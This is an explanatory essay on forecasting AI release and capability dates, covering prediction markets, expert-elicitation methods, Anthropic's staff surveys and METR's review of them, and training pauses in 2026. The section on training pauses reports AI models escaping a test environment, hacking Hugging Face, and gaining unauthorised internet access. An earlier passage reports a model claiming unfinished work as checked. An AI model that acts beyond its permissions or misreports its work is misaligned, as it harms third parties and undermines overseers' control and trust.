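Employees who won't discuss a launch date in public might still bet on it. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Bets on the release of one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*.

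Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model comes out by Friday, and costs 30 cents. An employee who has seen the launch plan and is 95% sure of it can expect to make 65 cents on each one:

0.95 × $1.00 − $0.30 = $0.65

If she buys enough of them, the price rises towards 95 cents. Anyone watching learns that somebody is very confident, but not who it is. A false rumour or a rich gambler with a hunch could cause the same jump.

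The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. They have good reason to, since a sudden rise in the market price can reveal a launch date to competitors. An engineer who can hold up a release could also bet on a delay and then cause one, and the people on the other side of an insider's bet lose money to someone who already knew the outcome. But the better companies prevent these bets, the less we can learn from market prices about what staff think.

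Markets are also least informative about the dates that matter most. An employee may know that a model will launch on Thursday, but nobody inside a company knows what year AGI will arrive. Traders on the big markets put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in the following year at 11% to 15%. That contract pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, which it can do whenever it likes, so the price partly measures how bold traders expect its publicity to be. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, traders thought AGI was about equally likely to come before or after 2036.

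Staff can inform a market without betting in secret. Someone posted Jurkovic's poll for the traders in *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a public market on METR's measurements. The traders learned how many people had answered and on what condition, which they could not have learned from a change in the price.

### Which way the gaps run

| Official date | Technical view | Stated condition | Outcome by 30 November 2026 |
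|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, December 2020: full autonomy for customers "next year" | Couldn't say (9 March 2021) | 1 or 2 million miles for each driver interaction | Missed |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern by September 2026 | Same date, from the chief scientist | None, but "may be quite wrong" | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, October 2025: AI researcher by March 2028 | Same date, from the chief scientist | None, but "may be quite wrong" | Not yet due |
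| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Many expected it somewhat later (second-hand, November 2025) | None known | Not yet due |

In each of these cases, staff were less confident than their leaders, expected the system somewhat later, or agreed with them. The Apple engineers who were preparing in February 2026 to miss the company's internal March target for Siri also fit this pattern. An organization can still miss a date that its staff think is achievable. The team that checked Replicator's goal for the Pentagon thought it was achievable, but the department fielded too few drones by the deadline.

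These cases don't give a typical gap in months or years. Tesla's engineers named no date, "somewhat later" at Anthropic could mean one year or three, and OpenAI's gap is zero because the same man spoke for both executives and technical staff. The cases therefore provide no basis for adding a fixed correction for executive optimism, such as two years, to every official date.

It is uncertain even whether technical staff usually doubt official dates, because their disagreements are more likely to become public than their agreements. PlainSite asked for the notes of Tesla's call, and newspapers reported them because an engineer had contradicted his boss. Almost nobody would have been interested in a memo in which he agreed. Suppose that staff agree with the official date in 90 cases out of 100. If five of the ten disagreements and five of the 90 agreements become public, outsiders will see five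 of each and conclude that staff reject half of all official dates, when they actually reject one in ten.

Staff estimates can also be biased in the same direction as their employer's. Engineers who own shares gain when investors believe in a near date, and people who think AGI is coming soon are more likely to take a job building it. Both influences remain when an employee speaks anonymously. What staff say also depends on their audience. Moore had reason to sound cautious in front of a regulator, and might have sounded more hopeful in front of Tesla's investors.

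## How to ask technical staff for an estimate

A board member, a regulator or a large customer can often ask engineers directly instead of waiting for their doubts to leak. A set procedure for doing this is called an elicitation. It needs more care than an ordinary survey, because two reasonable versions of a question can produce answers decades apart.

### The procedure

Suppose a supplier has told an immigration ministry that its AI system will decide half of all visa applications without a caseworker by 31 December 2027. The ministry has the right to question the supplier's engineers. It could go about it like this:

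1. Choose the respondents. The ministry needs people who build or test the system, from more than one team, and not only those whom the supplier's managers recommend. It should record how many people it invited, since those who decline may be the doubters.
2. Define the event. "Decide" could mean issuing the final decision or only recommending one. The ministry should settle this, and the other resolution criteria, before it asks anyone.
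3. Write down the conditions. One engineer may be assuming that enough chips arrive, and another that the courts will allow automated refusals. Everyone should estimate the date on the same stated conditions and then give a separate probability for the conditions, so that the ministry can combine the two later.
4. Ask for more than one number. The engineers can name the dates by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of success. Or they can give the probability of success by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. The supplier's own date should be on that list without a label, so that fewer people use it as a starting point.
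5. Collect the first answers privately. A junior engineer who has just heard the chief scientist's figure will probably stay close to it.
6. Let people discuss their reasons. A facilitator shows everybody the anonymous answers and asks what could explain the highest and the lowest.
7. Ask again, still privately. Nobody has to move towards the middle.
8. Combine the answers. The simplest way is to average the second-round probabilities for each date. The ministry should keep the individual answers too, because they show how much people disagree.

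Suppose five engineers first give the end of 2027 probabilities of 15%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 85%, an average of 38%. During the discussion, the most confident one turns out to be counting applications where a caseworker clicks "approve" on the system's recommendation. The ministry's definition excludes these, so she drops to 50%. Two of the others hear that a late component has arrived and go up by five points each. The second round is then 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%:

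(20 + 25 + 30 + 40 + 50) ÷ 5 = 33

The average has moved by only five points, but all five people are now estimating the same thing.

Averaging probabilities is safer than averaging dates. An engineer who thinks the system will never decide half the applications can't give a date, and leaving her out would make the group look more optimistic than it is. She can give a probability close to zero for each date, so the average can include her view.

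### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers have developed several versions of this procedure. They differ mainly in whether people talk to each other and whether everyone's answer counts equally.

Delphi, a method developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, keeps participants anonymous. They fill in a questionnaire, receive a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually for at least two rounds. Since they never meet, nobody can dominate through rank or by talking the most. In a 1999 review of experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five cases, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Many of the experiments tested students on general-knowledge questions, so they are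 weaker evidence about engineers forecasting their own work.

The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants research the question alone and give a private first answer. They then talk to each other, in person or online, and give a private second answer. For a quantity such as a cost or a number of months, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. Starting with the extremes discourages people from settling on a best guess and adding a narrow margin to it.

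Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA by having 76 people, in eight groups, forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They reported in 2018 that the pooled answers almost always beat individuals' answers. Discussion improved the answers further and helped clear up ambiguous wording.

Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the participants don't. For each question, a participant gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated participant should find the truth below her lowest value about once, above her highest about once, between her lowest and middle values about nine times, and between her middle and highest values about nine times.

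Suppose instead that the truth falls below her range four times, above it four times, and inside it twelve times, six on each side of her middle estimate. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. Hers is about 0.006, compared with 1 for someone whose answers fall exactly as they should. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the person's ranges are, so someone who gives enormous ranges that are always right doesn't get much influence either. The organiser can also set a minimum accuracy score, below which a person's answers get no weight.

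Cooke, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, and Abigail Colson tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. Weighted answers beat unweighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies. They were more informative but somewhat less well calibrated, so their advantage depends on how much an organiser values narrow ranges.

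At an AI company, the test questions could come from internal records. Engineers could estimate how many days the last few training runs took, or what a new model scored on a benchmark whose results they haven't seen. Someone who does well on these questions may still be poor at forecasting five years ahead, which can't be tested the same way because the answers aren't known yet.

IDEA with equal weights is a sensible default for a dozen busy engineers, because the most common problem is that they understand the question differently. Cooke's weights are worth the trouble if they still disagree widely after talking and the company has enough records to test the engineers on.

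### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish machine-learning papers, tested the effect of wording by randomly giving respondents different versions of its questions. In its 2016 survey, some people named the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, rather than the 50% implied by the first group's answers. Asking for the probability by a given year also led to later forecasts for most individual jobs and tasks.

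Asking about all occupations, rather than all tasks, made an even bigger difference. Respondents asked about occupations began by considering particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Their median estimate for a 50% chance was 90 years away, compared with 40 years for those asked about tasks. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 0.01% for occupations, compared with 10% for tasks.

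People usually quote the 2023 edition, which AI Impacts published in January 2024 with 2,778 respondents. The medians mentioned earlier, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, come from that edition. The gap was even wider in the 2022 survey, where the dates were 2060 and 2164. AI Impacts combined answers from people who gave years with answers from people who gave probabilities, so neither version alone would necessarily have produced 2047.

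Nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate forecast, since neither milestone has happened. AI Impacts had enough respondents to split them between the wordings, but someone with only 12 engineers should ask each of them both questions and point out any contradiction. If an engineer names 2031 as her 50% date and then gives a 30% chance by the end of 2031, she has to decide which answer she believes. It also helps to have people list the hardest parts of a job before they estimate when AI will do all of it.

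### Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed stronger safety precautions. Its policy required them for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The model had done so well on the company's automated tests that most of the tests could no longer rule this out. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the decision therefore rested mainly on the answers of 16 technical staff.

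They considered whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks) could enable Opus 4.6 to replace an entry-level researcher in their own field.

| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. For example, some had written that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

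It was reasonable to check answers that contradicted each other. But some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds after a conversation. If one in five of them had done so, about two would have moved to "likely":

11 × 0.20 = 2.2

Because Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given the worrying answers, the number of those answers could fall but not rise.

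#### METR's objections

METR examined the survey when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on the same results. Anthropic gave METR the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's most serious complaints, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, are about the answer scale and whether staff can judge such things at all.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, which few people would call a low risk over three months, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

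METR rated several other problems as minor. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the stronger precautions applied. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have led people to give low estimates. The follow-up could also have pressured the five people. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only the summaries to check.

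Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had thought a replacement was likely, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about one time in 20:

0.83^16 = 0.05

METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR suggested reporting that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

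Another objection concerned the choice of event. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only decided what to study. Research might then move much faster, but a survey that asked only about fully replacing researchers would miss this.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, but it made no redactions.

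#### What Anthropic did next

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Those five were 28% of the group, close to the 31% who initially gave such answers about Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic published the answers without following up, though it suspected that talking with respondents would have lowered the numbers.

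The survey also mattered less by then. Anthropic had changed its threshold, which a model would now cross by replacing the company's entire research and engineering staff or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic based its verdict mainly on what employees had seen while using the model.

In June, Anthropic supported its verdict on Claude Mythos 5 with examples from 886 everyday uses of the model. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic also used CoBench, an internal test in which models look for the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Records like these are harder to bias than 16 ticked boxes. But they describe a model's present failures, so Anthropic would still need to ask somebody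 how soon its engineers could fix them.

### The question as it should have been asked

A better version of the February question would describe a trial that Anthropic could actually run:

- Event: On 1 May 2026, your team gives Claude Opus 4.6 the next 20 tasks that it would have given to an entry-level researcher. The model completes at least 18 of them to the standard you would expect from that person, with no more supervision.
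- Conditions: Until then, two engineers work full time on the model's tools and scaffolding. Nobody replaces it with a newer model.
- Probability: What is the chance of this, from 0% to 100%? What would it be if the trial took place today? And on 1 August?
- Partial automation: What is the chance that by 1 May the model does all your team's engineering and experiments, while people only choose what to study?
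- Reasons: Which kind of task would the model be most likely to fail?
- Experience: How many hours have you spent using this model?

The figures of 18 tasks and two engineers are arbitrary, but everyone would be estimating the same thing, and the trial would show who was right. The free scale lets people distinguish 1% from 40%. METR suggested either a free scale or an extra "very unlikely" option for probabilities below 1%.

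The survey should have a neutral title, and staff shouldn't learn which decision depends on it until they have given their first answers. If Anthropic wants to discuss the answers, it should talk to everyone, or to people chosen at random from both sides, and publish the results from before and after those discussions.

It is less clear whom to ask. Anthropic had previously surveyed its heaviest users, but worried that their work might be unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from ordinary research and maintenance roles. It acknowledges, however, that someone who has barely used a model can't judge it well. The hours question would let Anthropic report the two groups separately.

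### Can staff judge even the present?

Forecasts of what AI will do often start from a sense of how much it helps now, and skilled people can get that badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

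On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have felt they finished in 80 minutes when they actually needed 119. METR describes this 39-minute gap as people overestimating AI's effect by 40 percentage points.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR repeated the trial later in 2025, and the results suggested a speed-up of roughly 4% to 20%. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected a lot from AI were less willing to join a trial that required them to work without it on some tasks. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, writes that this reluctance has since made such a trial impossible. He also attributes part of the original misjudgement to developers' inexperience with AI tools, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. The later results don't show that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them.

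A cheaper method is to study the records of people's work with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. The estimated times were about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time staff actually spent. These figures cover only work that staff had chosen to do with AI, so they don't show how much faster the seven people worked overall. They also depend on how accurate the AI model's estimates were.

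#### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Questions about the value of the work produced lower medians, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken far longer by hand but may hardly matter to the project.

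METR found a meaningful discrepancy even between answers to two questions that should have produced equivalent answers. It asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second.

Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, showing respondents the trial's results before they answer might help, though METR also thinks its staff may be overcorrecting.

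The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while a much higher share of its own staff and their contacts did, and METR paid most participants.

#### Anthropic's fourfold gain

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. The company's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

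Ryan Greenblatt doubted that AI had sped up Anthropic's work this much. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guessed, with low confidence, that the speedup was about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. Other forecasters have used his private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labour.

The two sides may be measuring different things. Greenblatt imagines that everyone at the company works faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but has no AI. His figure is the speed at which the company would find this exactly as useful as having AI. A respondent might instead think only of the tasks for which she uses AI. Suppose her day consists of four hours of coding and four hours of other work, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The same day's work now takes five hours instead of eight:

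8 ÷ 5 = 1.6

A staff member could report a fourfold gain and Greenblatt could call the same gain 1.6-fold, and both would be honest. It isn't clear how Anthropic's respondents understood the question, and Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published almost no details of the poll.

If Greenblatt came to believe that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, his median estimate for when AI will fully automate coding would drop from four years away to about 1.3. A forecaster who read the poll's "4x" this way when staff meant something narrower could predict that automation almost three years too early.

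Kwa started from how much code Anthropic produces instead of how productive its staff feel. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per person each day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI didn't help with the other half. A standard economic model, in which output depends equally on both kinds of work, then gives:

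8^0.5 = 2.83

The result depends surprisingly little on how easily code can replace other work, and more on whether the new code is worth less than the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers seem to have written very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they used AI. Kwa corrects for this, and for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, and gets a range of about 1.8 to 2.1. His overall estimate is 2.5 times, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His estimate falls between Greenblatt's and that of Anthropic's staff, but the truth may lie elsewhere, because he too had to guess how much the extra code was worth.

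Anthropic has also found that staff's first impressions of AI's achievements can be too generous. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one than they first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person gave it. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated.

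Someone surveying engineers can reduce these errors by asking about value instead of speed, and by using work records wherever they exist. METR recommends also asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the engineers. Greenblatt would prefer to ask employees who understand exactly what each measure means, even if they aren't typical of the staff.

Surveying the same people again would also help. METR's respondents thought AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. If METR surveys them again then, it can compare their forecasts with what they report, although both could still be too high.

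## From conditional estimates to a probability for the date

An engineer asked when a system will be ready may well answer "a year, if nothing goes wrong". To plan around that answer, a customer also needs to know how likely something is to go wrong, and the chance that the system would still be ready within a year if it did.

### The law of total probability

The law of total probability gives the overall chance of an event. List every situation that could arise, multiply the chance of each situation by the chance of the event in that situation, and add up the results. In symbols, if exactly one of the situations B₁, B₂, … Bₙ must happen:

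P(A) = P(A | B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) × P(B₂) + … + P(A | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ)

P(A | B₁) means the probability of A given B₁. The commuter whose train might not run was a case with two situations.

A hypothetical AI company promises a system in twelve months. Its staff give a 70% chance that the chips arrive on time and an 80% chance that nobody pauses training. We assume for now that these events are independent, so late chips make a pause neither more nor less likely.

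| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of success within a year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 60% | 0.336 |
| One fails | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 | 25% | 0.095 |
| Both fail | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 5% | 0.003 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.434 |

The chance of success within the year is therefore about 43%, well below the 60% that a press release might quote.

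A customer also needs the company to release the system. If a success has a 70% chance of leading to a release within the same year, the chance of deployment is about 30%:

0.434 × 0.70 = 0.304

Companies sometimes hold back finished models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. If a model reached the predicted capability in month ten of a twelve-month forecast, a four-month delay would push its deployment two months past the deadline.

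### When one problem makes another likelier

The two conditions may not be independent. An export ban, for example, could both delay the chips and interrupt training. The table below keeps the 70% and 80% but changes how often both conditions fail together. It also adds two kinds of project, one that has no chance unless both conditions hold and one that keeps its 60% chance as long as either holds.

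| Chance that both conditions fail | Staff's estimates | Both conditions essential | Either condition enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 42.5% | 30% | 60% |
| 6% (independent) | 43.4% | 33.6% | 56.7% |
| 20% (every pause comes with late chips) | 45.5% | 42% | 49% |

With the staff's estimates, the correlation hardly matters. It matters much more when a project needs both conditions, where it raises the chance of success because problems that occur together leave more years without any. If the project has a backup, the correlation lowers that chance, because the backup tends to fail when the main option does.

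The estimates for the individual conditions can matter more than correlation. If the chance of avoiding a pause is 50% instead of 80%, the probability of success calculated from the staff's other figures falls to 34%, a bigger drop than any correlation in the table could cause.

### Why parallel tasks finish late

Suppose four teams work at the same time on chips, data, training software and safety tests. Each has a 50% chance of finishing within twelve months, and the system needs all four. If the teams' delays are independent, the chance that everything is ready in twelve months is only about 6%:

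0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

A plan that depends on four teams is finished only when the slowest team is, so three teams finishing early can't make up for one finishing late. If each team's task is equally likely to take any time from 8 to 16 months, independently of the others, the median is 12 months for each task but 14.7 months for the whole plan. Even if every team leader gave an honest median, a chief executive who announced 12 months would be late more than nine times in ten. Shared causes of delay reduce this problem because the teams would then tend to be late together.

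### The training pauses of 2026

"Nobody pauses training" was a real condition in 2026, and it failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Length | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Smaller runs by 18 August, largest planned run on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Mostly by 31 August |
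| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks from November | January 2027 at the earliest |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI paused this training after its models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later gave the restart date, 28 August, in its post *Path to Astra*.

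The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed after 11 days. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

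Anthropic's summer pause had a similar cause. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes AI agents taking unauthorised actions on the internet during tests. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's riskier training environments still needed a manual review or a software update, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

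These similar failures matter to a customer who uses one company as a backup for the other. If each company has a 20% chance of pausing in a given year, and the pauses are independent, both will pause in only 4% of years. If the same kind of incident stops both, both could pause in as many as 20% of years.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced a delay because the company wanted better security and alignment before training its next model. He said it would wait beyond January if it wasn't satisfied. No incident prompted the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so the delay can't be checked. But it adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false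 statement would carry legal risk.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and it wants Congress to make all frontier AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. If a project needed three such waits, the proposed rule could delay it by six to nine months, minus any time saved by doing other research during the waits.

The effect of a pause depends on its length. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, although its largest run was delayed for longer. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet on 6 September it declared that it had met its research-intern goal, by its own measurements, weeks early. Anyone asking an engineer about the chance of "a pause" should therefore specify a minimum length. After 2026, an 80% probability looks too high for a year without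 any interruption, but it might be reasonable for a year without one lasting three months.

### How a forecast loses its condition

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts with a much broader condition. Since August 2026, its dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they hadn't been clear about this before. Their supporting material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but some of them had assumed there would be none.

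This makes their older dates harder to compare with the new ones. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines automated coding as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader who wanted an unconditional date couldn't have known whether the forecasters had already allowed for a possible slowdown, or how much to add if they hadn't.

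*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A superhuman AI researcher is a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The post also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. But its full title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, left out the condition that there be no slowdown.

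Other people also left the condition out of their summaries. Tadepalli (2026) wrote in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." In *AI #194*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Kokotajlo now had a "baseline scenario" of an intelligence explosion in 2027, but warned readers not to treat such predictions as assurances. In a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi pointed out that the timelines would lengthen if companies or governments slowed development.

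Some invented numbers show what the missing clause can do. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a substantial slowdown and a 15% chance with one. If the chance of avoiding a slowdown is 70%, then:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.465

A forecast of "probably in 2027" has become "probably not in 2027", although nobody has changed their mind about the technology.

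The forecasters want the condition to fail. On 1 December, Lifland (2026) called in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. If governments agree and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the conditional forecast will be void, but critics who remember only the title will probably count it as wrong.

It would help to define "substantial" before then. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The condition may already have failed by Amodei's standard, but almost certainly not by Lifland's.

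Tadepalli disputes a different step in the argument. He writes that evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't show that an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything, since progress in other fields may need data that is slow to collect. A reader who accepts that AI research will be automated still needs a separate probability that such AI would soon follow.

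### The planning fallacy

Combining conditional estimates accounts only for conditions that somebody has listed. Replicator's planners assumed a normal budget process, and probably nobody asked them to estimate the chance of wildfires near a drone factory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of expecting a project to go to plan even when similar ones have run late.

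In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted an average of 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took an average of 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

In another of the group's experiments, students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% had finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. Engineers asked for a 99% date may therefore give one that they miss far more than 1% of the time.

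Students in the 1994 experiments became much less optimistic after they recalled similar assignments and explained how that experience applied to the present one. Recalling the assignments without explaining the connection did little. The students also didn't underestimate how long other people would take, so a colleague from another team may give a better date than the person doing the work. But these were students working on essays and theses, and the findings may not apply to an AI company, which has project managers whose job is to anticipate delays.

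### Starting from similar projects

Kahneman had made the mistake himself. He was working on a school textbook with a group that expected to finish in about two years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave his own estimate of about two years, and the book ended up taking eight.

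Reference-class forecasting turns the question to the expert into a procedure. The forecaster picks a set of similar finished projects, lists how far each one overran, and adds enough to the new estimate to reach an acceptable level of risk. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, helped the British government introduce it for transport costs in 2004. Past rail projects suggested adding 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh, with a base estimate of £255 million, the safer budget was:

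£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

Delays can be treated the same way, and software projects are closer to AI than trams are. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but an average can hide the worst cases. One project in six went over budget by 200% and over schedule by almost 70%, on average.

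NASA instead works from the project's own plan, but requires its managers to choose a confidence level. For large projects, staff estimate a range of durations and costs for each task, add known risks, and simulate the whole plan thousands of times. The share of simulations that meet both the budget and the date is the joint confidence level. Since 2009, NASA's general policy has been to commit to a budget and date with a joint confidence level of 70%, and to fund projects at a level of at least 50%. A 70% joint level is stricter than 70% for the budget and date separately, because two independent 70% chances give only a 49% chance of meeting both. Under a 70% rule, the invented AI company could not have announced twelve months, because its chance of finishing by then was 43%.

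The simulation still leaves out risks that nobody enters. In 2011 NASA replanned the James Webb Space Telescope for launch in October 2018. It launched more than three years late, in December 2021, but one delay isn't enough to discredit the policy.

### Applying slip ratios to March 2028

In mid-October 2025, OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher was 29.5 months away. Multiplying those 29.5 months by slip ratios from earlier cases gives a wide range of dates.

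| Earlier case | Slip ratio | Equivalent arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the ten AI products | 0.65 | May 2027 |
| OpenAI's research intern, by its own account | 0.93 | January 2028 |
| Tesla's round-the-clock service | 1.2 | September 2028 |
| Median AI product | At least 1.6 | September 2029 or later |
| Driverless cars in Britain | At least 2.1 | December 2030 or later |
| Google's cancelled model | None | Never |

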